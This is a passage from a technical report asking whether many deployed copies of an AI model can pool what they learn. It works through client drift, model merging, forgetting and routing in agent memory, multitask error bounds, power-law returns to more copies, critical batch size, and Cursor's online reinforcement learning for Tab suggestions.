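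Federated learning researchers call the avoidable part client drift. Between exchanges, each copy (or "client") moves toward its own best value instead of the best shared one. Suppose each training step in the example moves w by a tenth of the gradient. If A and B average after every step, w settles at 0.90, the same as in joint training. It settles at 0.71 with five steps between exchanges, at 0.61 with ten, and at 0.50 if each copy reaches its own best value before each exchange.

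*SCAFFOLD* (2019) introduced a correction for drift. The server keeps an estimate c of the direction in which the copies as a group want to move, and each copy keeps an estimate cᵢ of its own direction. While training alone, a copy uses

corrected gradient = own gradient + (c − cᵢ)

At w = 0.9, A's gradient is 0.9 and B's is −0.9, so the group's average is 0. A's corrected gradient is 0.9 + (0 − 0.9) = 0, and B's is also 0, so both copies stay at 0.9 however long they train before the next exchange. *SCAFFOLD* proves that the method converges no matter how much the copies' data differ. The method also works when only some of the copies take part in a round, but each copy must store an extra number for every weight. The error of 0.225 also remains, because the method converges on the joint compromise.

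A developer who merges forks only after training can't correct drift along the way. A common problem is sign conflict, where one fork has raised a weight and another has lowered it, so their changes cancel. TIES, a merging method from 2023, deals with this in three steps. It discards each fork's smallest changes. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining increases and the remaining decreases, and picks the direction with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the changes in that direction. If three forks have changed a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, the plain average is about +0.13. The increases total 0.8 and the decreases 0.4, so TIES averages the two increases and gets +0.4.

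TIES can also undo dilution. If 99 forks made only tiny changes to a weight, the method discards those, and the one large change survives at full size. However, the fork that lowered the weight by 0.4 loses its change entirely, whereas plain averaging would have let it pull the result down. Voting works well when the minority change is noise, but badly when it is something only one copy has had the chance to learn. Copies are put in different jobs so that each will learn things the others don't.

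The more recent *Agent-Dice* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate updates more finely by looking for geometric agreement among them. It reports strong continual learning, with little extra computation, in agents that operate graphical interfaces and agents that use software tools. Merging what copies learn across hundreds of occupations would be a much broader task.

### Forgetting, in weights and in notes

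Forgetting was the first of these problems that researchers noticed, as early as 1989 according to the history in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). An agent can record what it learns in written notes without changing its weights, but it can still lose earlier notes when it rewrites them.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a frozen model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and three existing methods for learning without training. GEPA rewrites one block of instructions that the agent reads before every task. ReasoningBank stores lessons from each finished task and, before a new task, retrieves those from the task whose request was most similar to the new one. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the notes and the program that controls the agent, but it keeps an edit only if a test shows an improvement on the current work.

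The agents practised in blocks of 50 tasks, such as database questions, requests that require software tools, and simulated science experiments. The researchers didn't tell them when one block ended and the next began. After each block, the researchers tested the agents on separate tasks of every type, including types they had not yet practised.

Averaged over four sequences, GEPA gained the most on the group it had just practised, 6.2 percentage points, but also lost the most through interference with the other groups, 4.3 points. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9, and Meta-Harness gained 2.2 and lost 2.1. All three still finished ahead of an agent that had learned nothing, by 3.7, 2.5 and 1.4 points respectively, so interference removed a large part of the benefit but not all of it.

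The clearest case of forgetting involved two groups of requests that used the same tools and sounded almost alike. In the first group, the user left out a detail that the tool needed, so the agent should have asked for it. In the second, the user gave every detail, and the agent was penalized for needless questions. Before any practice, the agent asked in only about 5% of the cases with a missing detail. Practice with GEPA raised that to 29.8% and improved accuracy by 15.5 points. During 50 tasks from the second group, GEPA then rewrote the agent's instructions to call the tools straight away. Afterward, the agent asked for missing details in only 11.2% of cases, and 2.5 points of the accuracy gain remained.

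But those two jobs don't really conflict. "Ask if a detail is missing, otherwise go ahead" is the right rule for both, and the agent could see in each request whether a detail was missing. GEPA swung between cruder rules because it learned from one group at a time. So a clash between copies may not mean that their jobs conflict. In the one-weight example the jobs did conflict, because the model had no way to tell them apart.

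Limited space also caused some of the forgetting. In one sequence, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034 when a new kind of work began, and by the end a 4.0-point gain on one of the databases had disappeared. When the researchers mixed the jobs in this sequence together to keep every group in view, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because the groups now competed for space in the instructions all the time. This is a bad sign for pooling through a single set of notes, since copies working in different jobs would send in their lessons mixed together in the same way.

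### Sound lessons in the wrong place

In the same experiments, accuracy on some groups of tasks fell before the agent had practised them, so forgetting can't explain the drop. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA's accuracy on requests with a missing detail was 6.8 points lower than at the start. The agent's instructions were now to explore the database and verify what it found. This is sensible for database questions, but it led the agent to search for missing details instead of asking the user for them.

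*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. An agent repairs faulty programs over 12 rounds. The faults fall into nine families, such as mistakes at the boundaries of a range or in the ordering of items, and some families come back later. After each round, a language model proposes a new piece of written advice, exactly 360 characters long. The agent adopts the advice only if it improves repairs in the current family, on tests the agent cannot see, and does not appreciably worsen repairs in families the agent has already met.

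The researchers took eight finished runs in which the agent had adopted a rule about boundaries and used it for everything. They calculated what the score would have been if the agent had used that rule only for boundary faults and its original advice for everything else. The rule, the decision to adopt it and the repaired programs all stayed the same. The average score on hidden tests was 0.713 with the rule applied everywhere and 0.816 with it confined to boundary faults. An agent that never learned anything scored 0.775. The same correct lesson can therefore make an agent better or worse, depending only on where the agent uses it.

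In 27 further runs with the families in random order, keeping advice separate by family scored 0.063 higher than sharing it and 0.055 higher than not learning at all. The agents adopted 63 pieces of advice, and the researchers saw no case in which adopting one did harm. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of separation. The shared memory had room for only one short piece of advice to cover all nine families, which is about as harsh a test of sharing as possible. The benchmark also labeled each fault with its family, and when the agent had to find the right advice by matching words instead, it scored 0.026 lower. Every piece of advice the agents adopted was the first for its family, so the runs didn't test whether later revisions would spoil earlier advice.

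*Routed Continual Learning*, by Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta (2026), studied a setting closer to pooled learning. It gave agents 398 tasks of seven very different kinds in random order: fixing bugs in a codebase, querying a database, playing poker against predictable opponents, forecasting sales, estimating outcomes for groups of people from partial studies, monitoring radio transmitters and handling banking customers. The first six kinds come from *Continual Learning Bench*, which found that simply keeping the history of earlier tasks in the context worked better than purpose-built memory systems, but ran each kind of task separately.

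Philip and colleagues compared four arrangements. In the first, the agent started every task with no memory. In the second, all tasks shared a single history. In the third, a language model acting as a router read each new task and short descriptions of the existing task groups, then either added the task to a group or started a new one. The agent saw only that group's history. In the fourth, the router also chose among five kinds of memory, including written strategies and statistical models for numerical data. Nobody told the router what kind of task each one was. A score of 0 matches a published result for a system without memory, and 1 is the maximum.

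| Model | No memory | One shared history | Routed histories | Routed, with a choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

The researchers also measured how much each arrangement improved on the same model without memory, using a scale where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect score. The shared history gained an average of only 0.015, compared with 0.222 for routed histories and 0.280 for routing with a choice of memory. The full system also cost 65% to 72% less to run than the shared history because the agent had less to read.

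Part of the difference comes from space, not from irrelevant experience cancelling out relevant experience. A history could hold at most 100,000 tokens, after which the oldest material dropped out. All seven kinds of task shared one history, while every routed group had 100,000 tokens of its own. The shared history may therefore have failed partly because it had lost the useful material by the time the agent needed it. ReasoningBank, which retrieves only a few relevant lessons at a time, didn't consistently benefit when the router divided its store. This suggests the important thing is to show the agent the right lessons, whether or not they sit in separate stores.

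None of these tasks is a whole job. *Continual Learning Exam* comes closer, with 120 assignments drawn from 89 professional roles. Each assignment has five levels that build on one another. In one, an engineer first works out which upstream bug fixes affect a company's chips and later writes up the faults for customers. The agents went through all the assignments in a fixed order. Their weights were frozen, but they could keep notes and skills from one assignment to the next. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the 600 levels and finished 28 of the 120 assignments when given feedback and a second attempt at any level it failed. An agent that failed a level could not go on to the next, so a single early mistake could make it miss up to five levels.

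That score measures how well agents do long professional tasks, not interference. The team acknowledges that it hasn't run the same agents with their memory wiped between assignments, so nobody can tell whether notes from accountancy helped in engineering, did harm or made no difference.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) addresses this with two kinds of task sequence, covering coding, research and reasoning. In one, later tasks deliberately reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while the other doesn't guarantee that anything will be reusable. The deliberate sequences clearly separated memory designs that learned well from those that didn't. In the ordinary sequences, and on new tasks outside them, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The *ContinualSkillBench* results are consistent with this, since working through 100 related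 subtasks in order generally helped, though how much varied widely by model and field. Pooling what copies learn from related tasks seems fairly safe, but copies spread across an economy would also do a great deal of unrelated work.

### Larger models, old examples and a claimed cure

A larger model has more weights, so two lessons are less likely to depend on the same ones. Infrequent averaging did less harm in Charles and colleagues' larger models, which is some evidence that size helps, although all of their copies were learning the same task.

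A larger model can handle jobs that disagree only if it can tell them apart. Suppose we add a second weight to the example and let the model use w = a + b × z, where z is 0 in job A and 1 in job B. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model gets both jobs exactly right, which removes the error of 0.225. Large language models can do something like this whenever the context shows which job they are doing. If two firms send the same request but want different answers, the context must also identify the firm.

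Greater ability also doesn't seem to protect a model from a badly chosen history. In the Meta experiments, Opus 5 scored well above Opus 4.7 without memory, but the shared history raised Opus 4.7's score by 0.032 and lowered Opus 5's by 0.009. The drop is small enough to be chance, and two models are too few to show a trend.

The standard remedy for forgetting is replay, which central training already uses when it mixes in older data. In 2016 and 2017, neural network researchers also tried penalizing changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks, distilling from the older model, and adding new parts to the network. In the one-weight example, replaying A's work while the model learns B's gives w = 0.9, which removes all of the avoidable error but doesn't reduce the disagreement. Replay also requires the developer to keep customers' records, and it can't protect a job that has no records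 yet. Cheng and colleagues' agent checked new advice against every family it had already encountered, but its boundary rule still did harm in the families it encountered later.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed, who have started a company called Oak Lab, make a much stronger claim. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He proposes two changes to how networks learn. First, every weight would get its own step size, which determines how far a new example can move it, and the network would learn those step sizes from experience. Most would be tiny, so a new lesson would change only a few weights. Second, the network would keep adding new units with random weights and learn through training which were useful.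 Sutton's group has published an algorithm for this second change, called continual backprop.

The step sizes are meant to protect old skills. The fresh units mainly address a different problem. Over a long period of training, a network uses up the random variety it started with and becomes less able to learn anything new. Sutton expects good results from combining the two and hopes to get them within a couple of years, so "curable" describes a research plan at this stage. Javed adds that developers couldn't switch an existing model over to these methods. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

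If they succeed, they will have a single learner that remembers what it has been through, but they won't have a way to merge ten thousand learners. Their success might even make merging harder. Hinton's argument for sharing weights relies on a given weight playing the same role in every copy. If each copy grew its own random units and kept whichever ones suited its job, units at the same position in two copies would soon do unrelated things, and averaging their weights would make no sense. The developer could still distil the copies into one model or go back to training centrally on their records.

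Javed doesn't seem to want pooling. He accepts that a developer can avoid much forgetting today by collecting examples from many users and updating the model on all of them at once. But he calls this very inefficient for someone who wants to teach a model something specific, and says he doesn't "want to fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. He would rather teach his own version. If most users feel the same way, a cure for forgetting will produce a very large number of excellent but separate versions of the model.

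### Does routing still count as pooling?

Separate modules with a router come closest to fully solving interference. The developer can leave the main weights fixed and train a small add-on for each kind of work, or keep a separate set of notes for each, as the Meta researchers did. In the one-weight example, this means keeping two forks, which gives an error of zero. Performance then depends on the router choosing the right module for each task.

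Routers already do well when tasks are as different as poker and banking. When Philip and colleagues replaced the router's choices with a fixed assignment based on the true source of each task, the score rose by only 0.008 for Opus 5 and 0.014 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by about 0.07 for the other two models. Routing is harder when the jobs are similar. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two groups had opposite rules about asking questions, but requests from one group resembled the other group's requests as closely as they resembled each other, so no similarity threshold could have separated them. By the end, 52% of the requests with a missing detail brought up a lesson from the wrong group, and ReasoningBank's gain on those requests had shrunk from 12.5 points to 4.5. A router would need other information to tell the groups apart, such as which customer sent the request or what the copy is trying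 to achieve.

Whether the result still counts as pooling depends on how many copies share a module. If 10,000 copies were divided equally among 50 kinds of work, each group of 200 would accumulate a year of one copy's experience every 44 hours. That is much slower than Drexler's 53 minutes for all 10,000 together, but still far faster than any person. Routing therefore leaves Drexler's version of the argument largely intact, but it again limits pooling to similar tasks, a restriction Patel had dropped.

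Routing prevents learning from transferring between groups. In the Meta system, each task reads from and updates a single group, so nothing the agent learns from sales forecasting can improve its banking work. Dividing the work into more groups reduces interference further, but leaves each group with less experience to learn from. At the extreme, every copy has its own group and nothing is pooled.

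Some designs fall in between. A copy could read from several groups at once, which Philip and colleagues suggest as a next step, or the developer could train the main weights on whatever proves useful in many groups and leave the rest in the add-ons. Nobody has tested even the simple version under realistic conditions. The Meta agents worked through their tasks one at a time, and each run used a single model. In deployment, thousands of copies would read and update the same group at the same time, sometimes acting on lessons that another copy had just replaced.

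## How much does each additional copy add?

Suppose developers solve these problems, and thousands of copies can merge what they learn without losing any of it. Each new copy then adds only what the others haven't already learned. That may be a lot if the copy is in its first week at an unusual firm, or nothing if it repeats the others' work.

### Shared and local knowledge

Some of what a copy learns in one job is useful in many others, such as how to spot a mistake in a spreadsheet. Some of it is useful only in that job, such as which of the firm's customers always pay late. Researchers in multitask representation learning, which studies how a model can learn many tasks through one set of shared features, have worked out how quickly each kind of knowledge builds up. Suppose there are T jobs with one copy in each, and every copy learns from n examples. The error on each job is then roughly

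error ≈ A/(nT) + B/n

A measures how much there is to learn that all the jobs share, and B measures how much is specific to each job. Every copy's examples help with the shared part, so A is divided by nT. Only a job's own n examples help with the part specific to that job.

Take A = 10,000, B = 100 and n = 100. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

| Jobs | Shared part | Local part | Error |
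|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1 | about 1.0 |

The first 1,000 jobs cut the error by almost 99%, and the next 999,000 cut the remaining error by only 9%. The part of the error that shrinks with more jobs equals the part that doesn't when the number of jobs, T, reaches A/B, which is 100 here. After that, adding more jobs can at most halve the error.

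*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) derives a rate of this form for tasks that share a small set of features. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) had already given the same split in a more general setting. The error from learning the shared features vanishes as the number of tasks grows, even if each task has few examples, while the error from learning each task's own part falls only with more examples of that task. The 2015 guarantee contains square roots, roughly √(A/(nT)) + √(B/n), as does the later one in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020). With the same numbers, the error is 11 for one job, 1.3 for 1,000 and 1.01 for a million, so it falls less steeply but still levels off at 1.

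These results give upper limits on error, so a real model may do better. They also depend on the tasks sharing useful features. For a job nobody has done before, Tripuraneni and colleagues also require the earlier tasks to be diverse enough that together they use all the features the new one might need. Ten thousand copies in similar call centres would meet this condition poorly, however many calls they took.

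Patel makes much the same point without the algebra. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said she had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed what makes people valuable, because her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and building a separate training pipeline for each such task wouldn't be worthwhile. Copies in other laboratories could teach the model what macrophages generally look like, but this laboratory's slides belong to B in the formula.

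Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once, for everybody, to use common tools such as web browsers. But he thinks people underrate how much company-specific skill most jobs require. If he is right, B is large compared with A, and additional copies in other companies soon stop helping much.

Even so, pooled knowledge could make local knowledge much quicker to acquire. In the example, a copy would need 10,100 examples to bring its error down to 1 if it started from nothing, but only 100 if it already had the shared part. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude more generally that, with enough earlier tasks, the number of examples a new task needs depends only on the complexity of its own part. The new copy must still learn the firm's habits for itself, but at the example's ratio, a year of learning would shrink to less than four days.

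Where the extra copies work also matters. A customer would gain far more from nine extra copies in its own office than from 9,000 in other offices. If 10,000 copies work in 10,000 different jobs, the error is 1.01. If the developer instead puts ten copies in each of 1,000 jobs, so that every job supplies 1,000 examples, the error is 0.11.

Knowledge probably has more than two levels. Conveyancers share knowledge that payroll clerks don't have, and conveyancers at one firm share knowledge that those at another firm don't. Each level would add a term to the formula, with the number of copies at that level in the denominator. The number of copies in the world is therefore seldom the number that matters to a given customer.

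### What the millionth consultant sees

Patel also doubts that copies in the same profession would keep finding new things. He expects each of the first thousand AI consultants to learn "a ton from deployment" and each of the next thousand to learn less. He wonders whether the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in copies cuts the remaining error by the same factor.

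Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, provides a simple model that produces such a law. His learner only memorises. If it has met a situation before, it knows the right response, and if the situation is new, it fails. Its error is therefore the chance that the next situation is one it hasn't met:

error = Σᵢ θᵢ × (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Here θᵢ is the probability of situation i and n is the number of situations met so far. For pooled copies, n is the total across all copies.

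Now suppose the situations follow Zipf's law, as word frequencies in a language roughly do. A few are very common and a great many are very rare, so that the i-th most common has a probability proportional to i^−(1+α). A small α means that rare situations make up more of the total. The copies have probably met every situation whose probability is well above 1/n, which takes them down the list to about rank

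n^(1/(1+α))

The situations beyond that rank are mostly new to them. The combined probability of everything after rank r is roughly proportional to r^−α, so the error comes to

error ∝ n^−β, where β = α/(1+α)

If every copy handles the same number of situations, n is proportional to the number of copies, so the remaining error falls as the number of copies to the power −β. This is the law Patel guessed.

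How much additional copies reduce the error depends on the exponent, β. A 1,000-fold increase in copies cuts the remaining error by a factor of about 32 if β = 0.5, but only halves it if β = 0.1. The table sets the error with one copy at 100%.

| Copies | Error left if β = 0.5 | Error left if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 2.2% | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 25% |

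Both columns fit Patel's description of the first and second thousand consultants, but they imply very different results for the millionth. Suppose each copy handles 1,000 situations. With β = 0.5 and Hutter's constants, fewer than one copy in thirty would meet anything new once a million were at work. With β = 0.1, the millionth copy would still find about 150 of its 1,000 situations new. It would add very little to the total because each of those situations is so rare, but the copies would be far from running out of unfamiliar situations.

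A low exponent therefore favours a prolonged gain over a rapid one. It also gives a slight advantage to whoever has the most copies, since a company with ten times as many as its rival would have only 21% less error.

Nobody knows the exponent for office jobs. For comparison, *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) cites a re-analysis of a well-known set of language-model training runs that put the exponent for the amount of training text at about 0.37. With that exponent, training on 1,000 times as much text divides by 12 or 13 the part of the error that more text can remove. But that figure describes how well a model predicts text, so products that already learn from many users are a better guide to how quickly returns diminish in use.

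We also don't know whether error on real jobs follows a power law. If a job consisted of 10,000 equally common situations, error would fall exponentially in Hutter's model. Once the copies had handled 100,000 situations between them, hardly anything would be new, and further copies would add almost nothing to what they learn. Very routine work may be like this. Hutter's learner also can't generalise, whereas a good consultant who has seen two failed mergers can say something sensible about a third. A model that generalises could learn the job from far fewer examples.

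Generalising may change the exponent as well. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies networks trained on artificial data with layers of structure, like sentences made of phrases made of words, in which some of the building rules were much rarer than others. When the networks classified whole examples, their error eventually fell with the same exponent as in Hutter's model, but only after a long initial stretch whose length depended on the layers. When they predicted the next token, the layered structure set the exponent, and the rarity of the rules affected only the details of the curve. Since language models learn mainly by predicting tokens, even a perfect count of how often each situation occurs at work might not be enough to predict how fast they would improve.

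The model also weights all failures equally. An accounts department cares more about missing the one fraudulent invoice in 10,000 than about misreading an unusual date format. If failures in rare situations tend to do the most damage, late copies are worth more than their effect on the error rate suggests.

### Why copies cannot replace rounds of learning

Learning happens in steps, and copies working at the same time all start from the same step. So far, this report has considered only the number of examples, not whether one copy collected them over a century or 10,000 copies collected them in a few days.

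Suppose a crowd on a foggy hillside is trying to reach the valley. One person's guess about which way is down may be wrong, but if a thousand people at the same spot compare guesses, they will get the direction almost exactly right. Ten thousand will do hardly any better, and they will still have to walk a mile further on and look again to learn which way the ground slopes there.

The gradient works the same way. Each example gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change, and averaging more examples reduces the noise. As long as the noise is large, doubling the batch size (the number of examples in one update) roughly doubles the progress from each update. Once the average is close to the true gradient, doubling the batch size again adds almost nothing. The gradient is accurate only near the current weights, so the update can't safely be much larger.

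McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with one equation:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates a model takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the total number of examples it uses. S_min is the fewest updates that could suffice, even with unlimited examples in each. E_min is the fewest examples that could suffice, if the model makes many small updates. The ratio E_min/S_min is the critical batch size. At that batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

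Suppose S_min is 1,000 and E_min is a million, so the critical batch size is 1,000. If each copy supplies one example per update, the first column below is also the number of copies.

| Examples per update | Updates needed | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

Going from 100 copies to 1,000 cuts the number of updates by 82%. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 cuts it by 8% but uses about nine times as many examples. Adding more copies never brings the number of updates below 1,000.

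The critical batch size varies widely between tasks. McCandlish and colleagues measured a value of 20 for a small network that reconstructs pictures of house numbers. They lacked the computing power to measure it for the five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2, but the noise in the gradients suggested a value of at least ten million observations. They expected larger values for harder and more varied tasks, whose examples have less in common, and found that the value typically grew tenfold or more during training. This is encouraging for pooled learning, because a very large number of copies might all contribute usefully when learning from a large mixture of difficult jobs, and that number might grow as the model improved.

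The published values also depend on the definition. *OpenGNS* (2026) contrasts the 2018 definition, the point where efficiency has fallen to 50%, with a later one that allows only 20% extra data. If the 2018 equation holds, the stricter definition gives a value one-fifth as large.

McCandlish and colleagues predicted the critical batch size from the noise in the gradients. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured it directly and found that the prediction was too low by several orders of magnitude. The researchers took saved versions of the OLMo language models from different stages of training, continued each one with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest that did not make training less effective. This critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens.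 The pattern was similar for models with one billion and seven billion weights. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical batch size rose, the researchers trained the smaller model with 43% fewer updates and got a slightly better result.

In the 2018 equation, a larger batch always uses more data to reach the same level of performance. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* that this fails under a now-common training schedule, which keeps the size of the updates constant for most of the run. In their experiments, with models of up to one billion weights, larger batches used more data early on but less data later. For each level of performance, they identify a minimum batch size, below which the model never reaches that level, and an optimal one that uses the least data. Both rise as the model improves. A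 developer with too few copies reporting at once might therefore be unable to reach the highest levels this way. But the revised equation still contains a minimum number of updates.

Schaipp gives batch size and updates separate terms. For a model of fixed size, his law is

error = floor + b/Mᵖ + c/K^q

where M is the batch size, K is the number of updates, and the other letters are constants fitted to training runs. However large M becomes, c/K^q remains. His fit also indicates how best to divide extra data between the two. If a developer has 1,000 times as much, the batches should be about 50 times larger and the updates about 20 times as numerous. Schaipp warns that some of the fitted constants are implausible, including a floor near zero, although the optimal batch size agrees well with earlier estimates.

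This limits pooled learning less when updates don't need fresh experience, as when a developer trains on stored logs. A copy that handles a million tokens a day would take 17 days to fill a batch of 17 million, while 10,000 copies would fill almost 600 batches a day, which the data centre could process one after another. More copies would then allow more updates as well as larger ones. The limit becomes serious when the model has to try something, see what happens and try again with improved weights, as in reinforcement learning. Running 10,000 copies doesn't help if none can yet get a client to agree to a project, because none of them can practise the later stages.

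*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B, an open language model. The model made eight attempts at each problem before every update. As the batch grew from 64 problems to 1,024, the model learned about equally fast per attempt, even though it was updated less often. This no longer held at 2,048 and 4,096 problems. The researchers adjusted only the size of the updates to suit each batch, so better tuning might raise the limit. When they doubled the batch without adjusting the update size, the model needed 67% more attempts to reach the same score.

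The largest batch in the range that worked contained 8,192 attempts at mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. If a million copies each finished one task, they would produce about 120 times as many attempts. The developer could divide these among 120 successive updates, but after the first update the remaining attempts would come from an outdated version of the model, and training methods work only if the attempts are not too outdated. A broad mixture of jobs would probably have a higher limit on batch size.

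Even with a much higher limit, the time between rounds would matter. Suppose a skill needs at least 100 rounds of trial and correction. If a copy learns within an hour whether it did well, the process could take less than a week. If feedback and retraining take a week, it would take nearly two years. A strategy consultant may have to wait a year to find out whether the advice was any good, so even ten rounds would take a decade, regardless of the number of copies.

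### Can enough copies make up for slow learning?

Each copy may also learn slowly. A reader who commented on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* granted that AI might need, for example, 1,000 times as much data as a person to become good at something. But the reader argued that the system as a whole could still learn new jobs faster than people do, because tens of thousands of copies would be collecting data.

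The arithmetic is simple:

speed relative to one person = number of copies ÷ data disadvantage

If an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same amount, 10,000 copies together learn ten times as fast as a person. They gather a year of one agent's experience in 53 minutes, as Drexler calculates, but take 36.5 days to learn what a person would learn in a year. The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that all the experience is relevant and that the copies can use it in parallel.

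The first of these assumptions becomes a problem when the copies are divided among different kinds of work. In the earlier routing example, 10,000 copies split among 50 kinds of work formed groups of 200. With learning this slow, each group would need five years to learn what a person learns in one. Ten copies at a single firm would need a century to learn the local habits that a person learns in a year. A large number of copies can therefore compensate for slow learning when many jobs share the same knowledge, but it helps least with the company-specific skills that Patel emphasises.

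Pooling could help indirectly by making each copy more efficient. If shared knowledge reduced the examples a firm must supply by a factor of 101, as in the case of A and B, a copy that had needed 1,000 times as much data as a person would need only about ten times as much. Ten copies at one firm could then together learn its ways about as fast as a new employee. But today's models have already learned much of the shared knowledge from the enormous amount of text they were trained on. If they still need 1,000 times as much data as a person despite this, the remaining gain from sharing may be much smaller than 101-fold.

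The commenter also conceded that the system couldn't learn to win wars this way, because nobody can deploy 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Copies that watch the same war mostly see the same things, so the number of wars limits how much the system can learn. The same limit would apply to Patel's consultants learning about financial crises and to a firm's own copies learning from its only merger.

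Ordinary work has a milder form of the same problem. All the copies in tax advice meet the same new tax law in the same month. Suppose the results of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. For estimating an average, N such copies are worth only

N/(1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, which is hardly noticeable between any two copies, 10,000 copies are worth 99. A million are worth almost exactly 100. McCandlish and colleagues assume independent examples, so correlated copies would reach the point of diminishing returns sooner than a simple count suggests.

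However, copies can also seek out the experience they need. The same commenter imagines a collective of AI agents that examines its own failures, talks to customers, notices which skill is holding it back and builds practice tasks for it, doing as much work as thousands of engineers. This would change the power law, because Hutter's learner meets situations at random, and most of them are common ones it has already seen. With α = 1, a million random situations include fewer than 2,000 different ones. If a developer could give the copies each situation once, in order of importance, they would get the same coverage from fewer than 2,000 attempts.

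In general, directing practice perfectly raises the exponent from α/(1+α) to α. An exponent of 0.5 becomes 1, so 1,000 times as many copies cut the remaining error by a factor of 1,000 instead of 32. An exponent of 0.1 becomes only 0.11, because copies that meet situations at random in such a job seldom meet the same one twice. Directed practice therefore helps least in the jobs with the most rare situations. It also requires somebody to know what is missing. Engineers can build a practice task for a type of fraud they have heard of, but not for one that nobody has noticed.

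All of these calculations also treat lessons as separate items that add up, but some may be worth more together. A copy that handles a builder's invoices may learn which customers pay late, and one that assesses loans for a bank may learn which builders go bankrupt. A model that knew both could warn the builder before the money ran out. Doubling the number of jobs roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 499,500 among 1,000 jobs to almost two million among 2,000. If even one pair in 1,000 yielded something useful, 1,000 jobs would produce about 500 such insights and a million jobs about 500 million. The returns from combining lessons would therefore increase with scale while the gains from each separate job were levelling off.

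The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, though, and it could easily be one in a billion. A million jobs would still yield about 500 insights, but somebody would have to find them among 500 billion pairs. The lessons would also need to be in the same place, which routing prevents.

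## What has happened where many deployments already train one model?

Several companies train one shared model on the work of many deployed copies, usually within a single line of work, and some have measured the results. Nobody has published a test of pooled learning across a whole economy. Economists have measured how much older products, such as search engines, improve as more people use them.

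### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor sells an editor for programmers. One feature, called Tab, predicts the next change a programmer will make and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the model behind it handled more than 400 million requests a day. All users share one model, and Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains it on their responses. In a simplified version of the scoring, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for showing a suggestion is

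0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore scores highest by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real scoring also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This training method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version before it can calculate the next update. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. About 25 to 33 million requests arrive during each cycle, though Cursor doesn't say how many it trains on. At this pace, a skill that needed 100 rounds of trial and correction would take about a week to learn.

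The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. If the old model had shown 100 suggestions and users had accepted 30, the new one would have shown 79 and users would again have accepted about 30. Rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to 49. Having fewer unwanted suggestions helps users concentrate, but the model seems mostly to have learned when not to make a suggestion.

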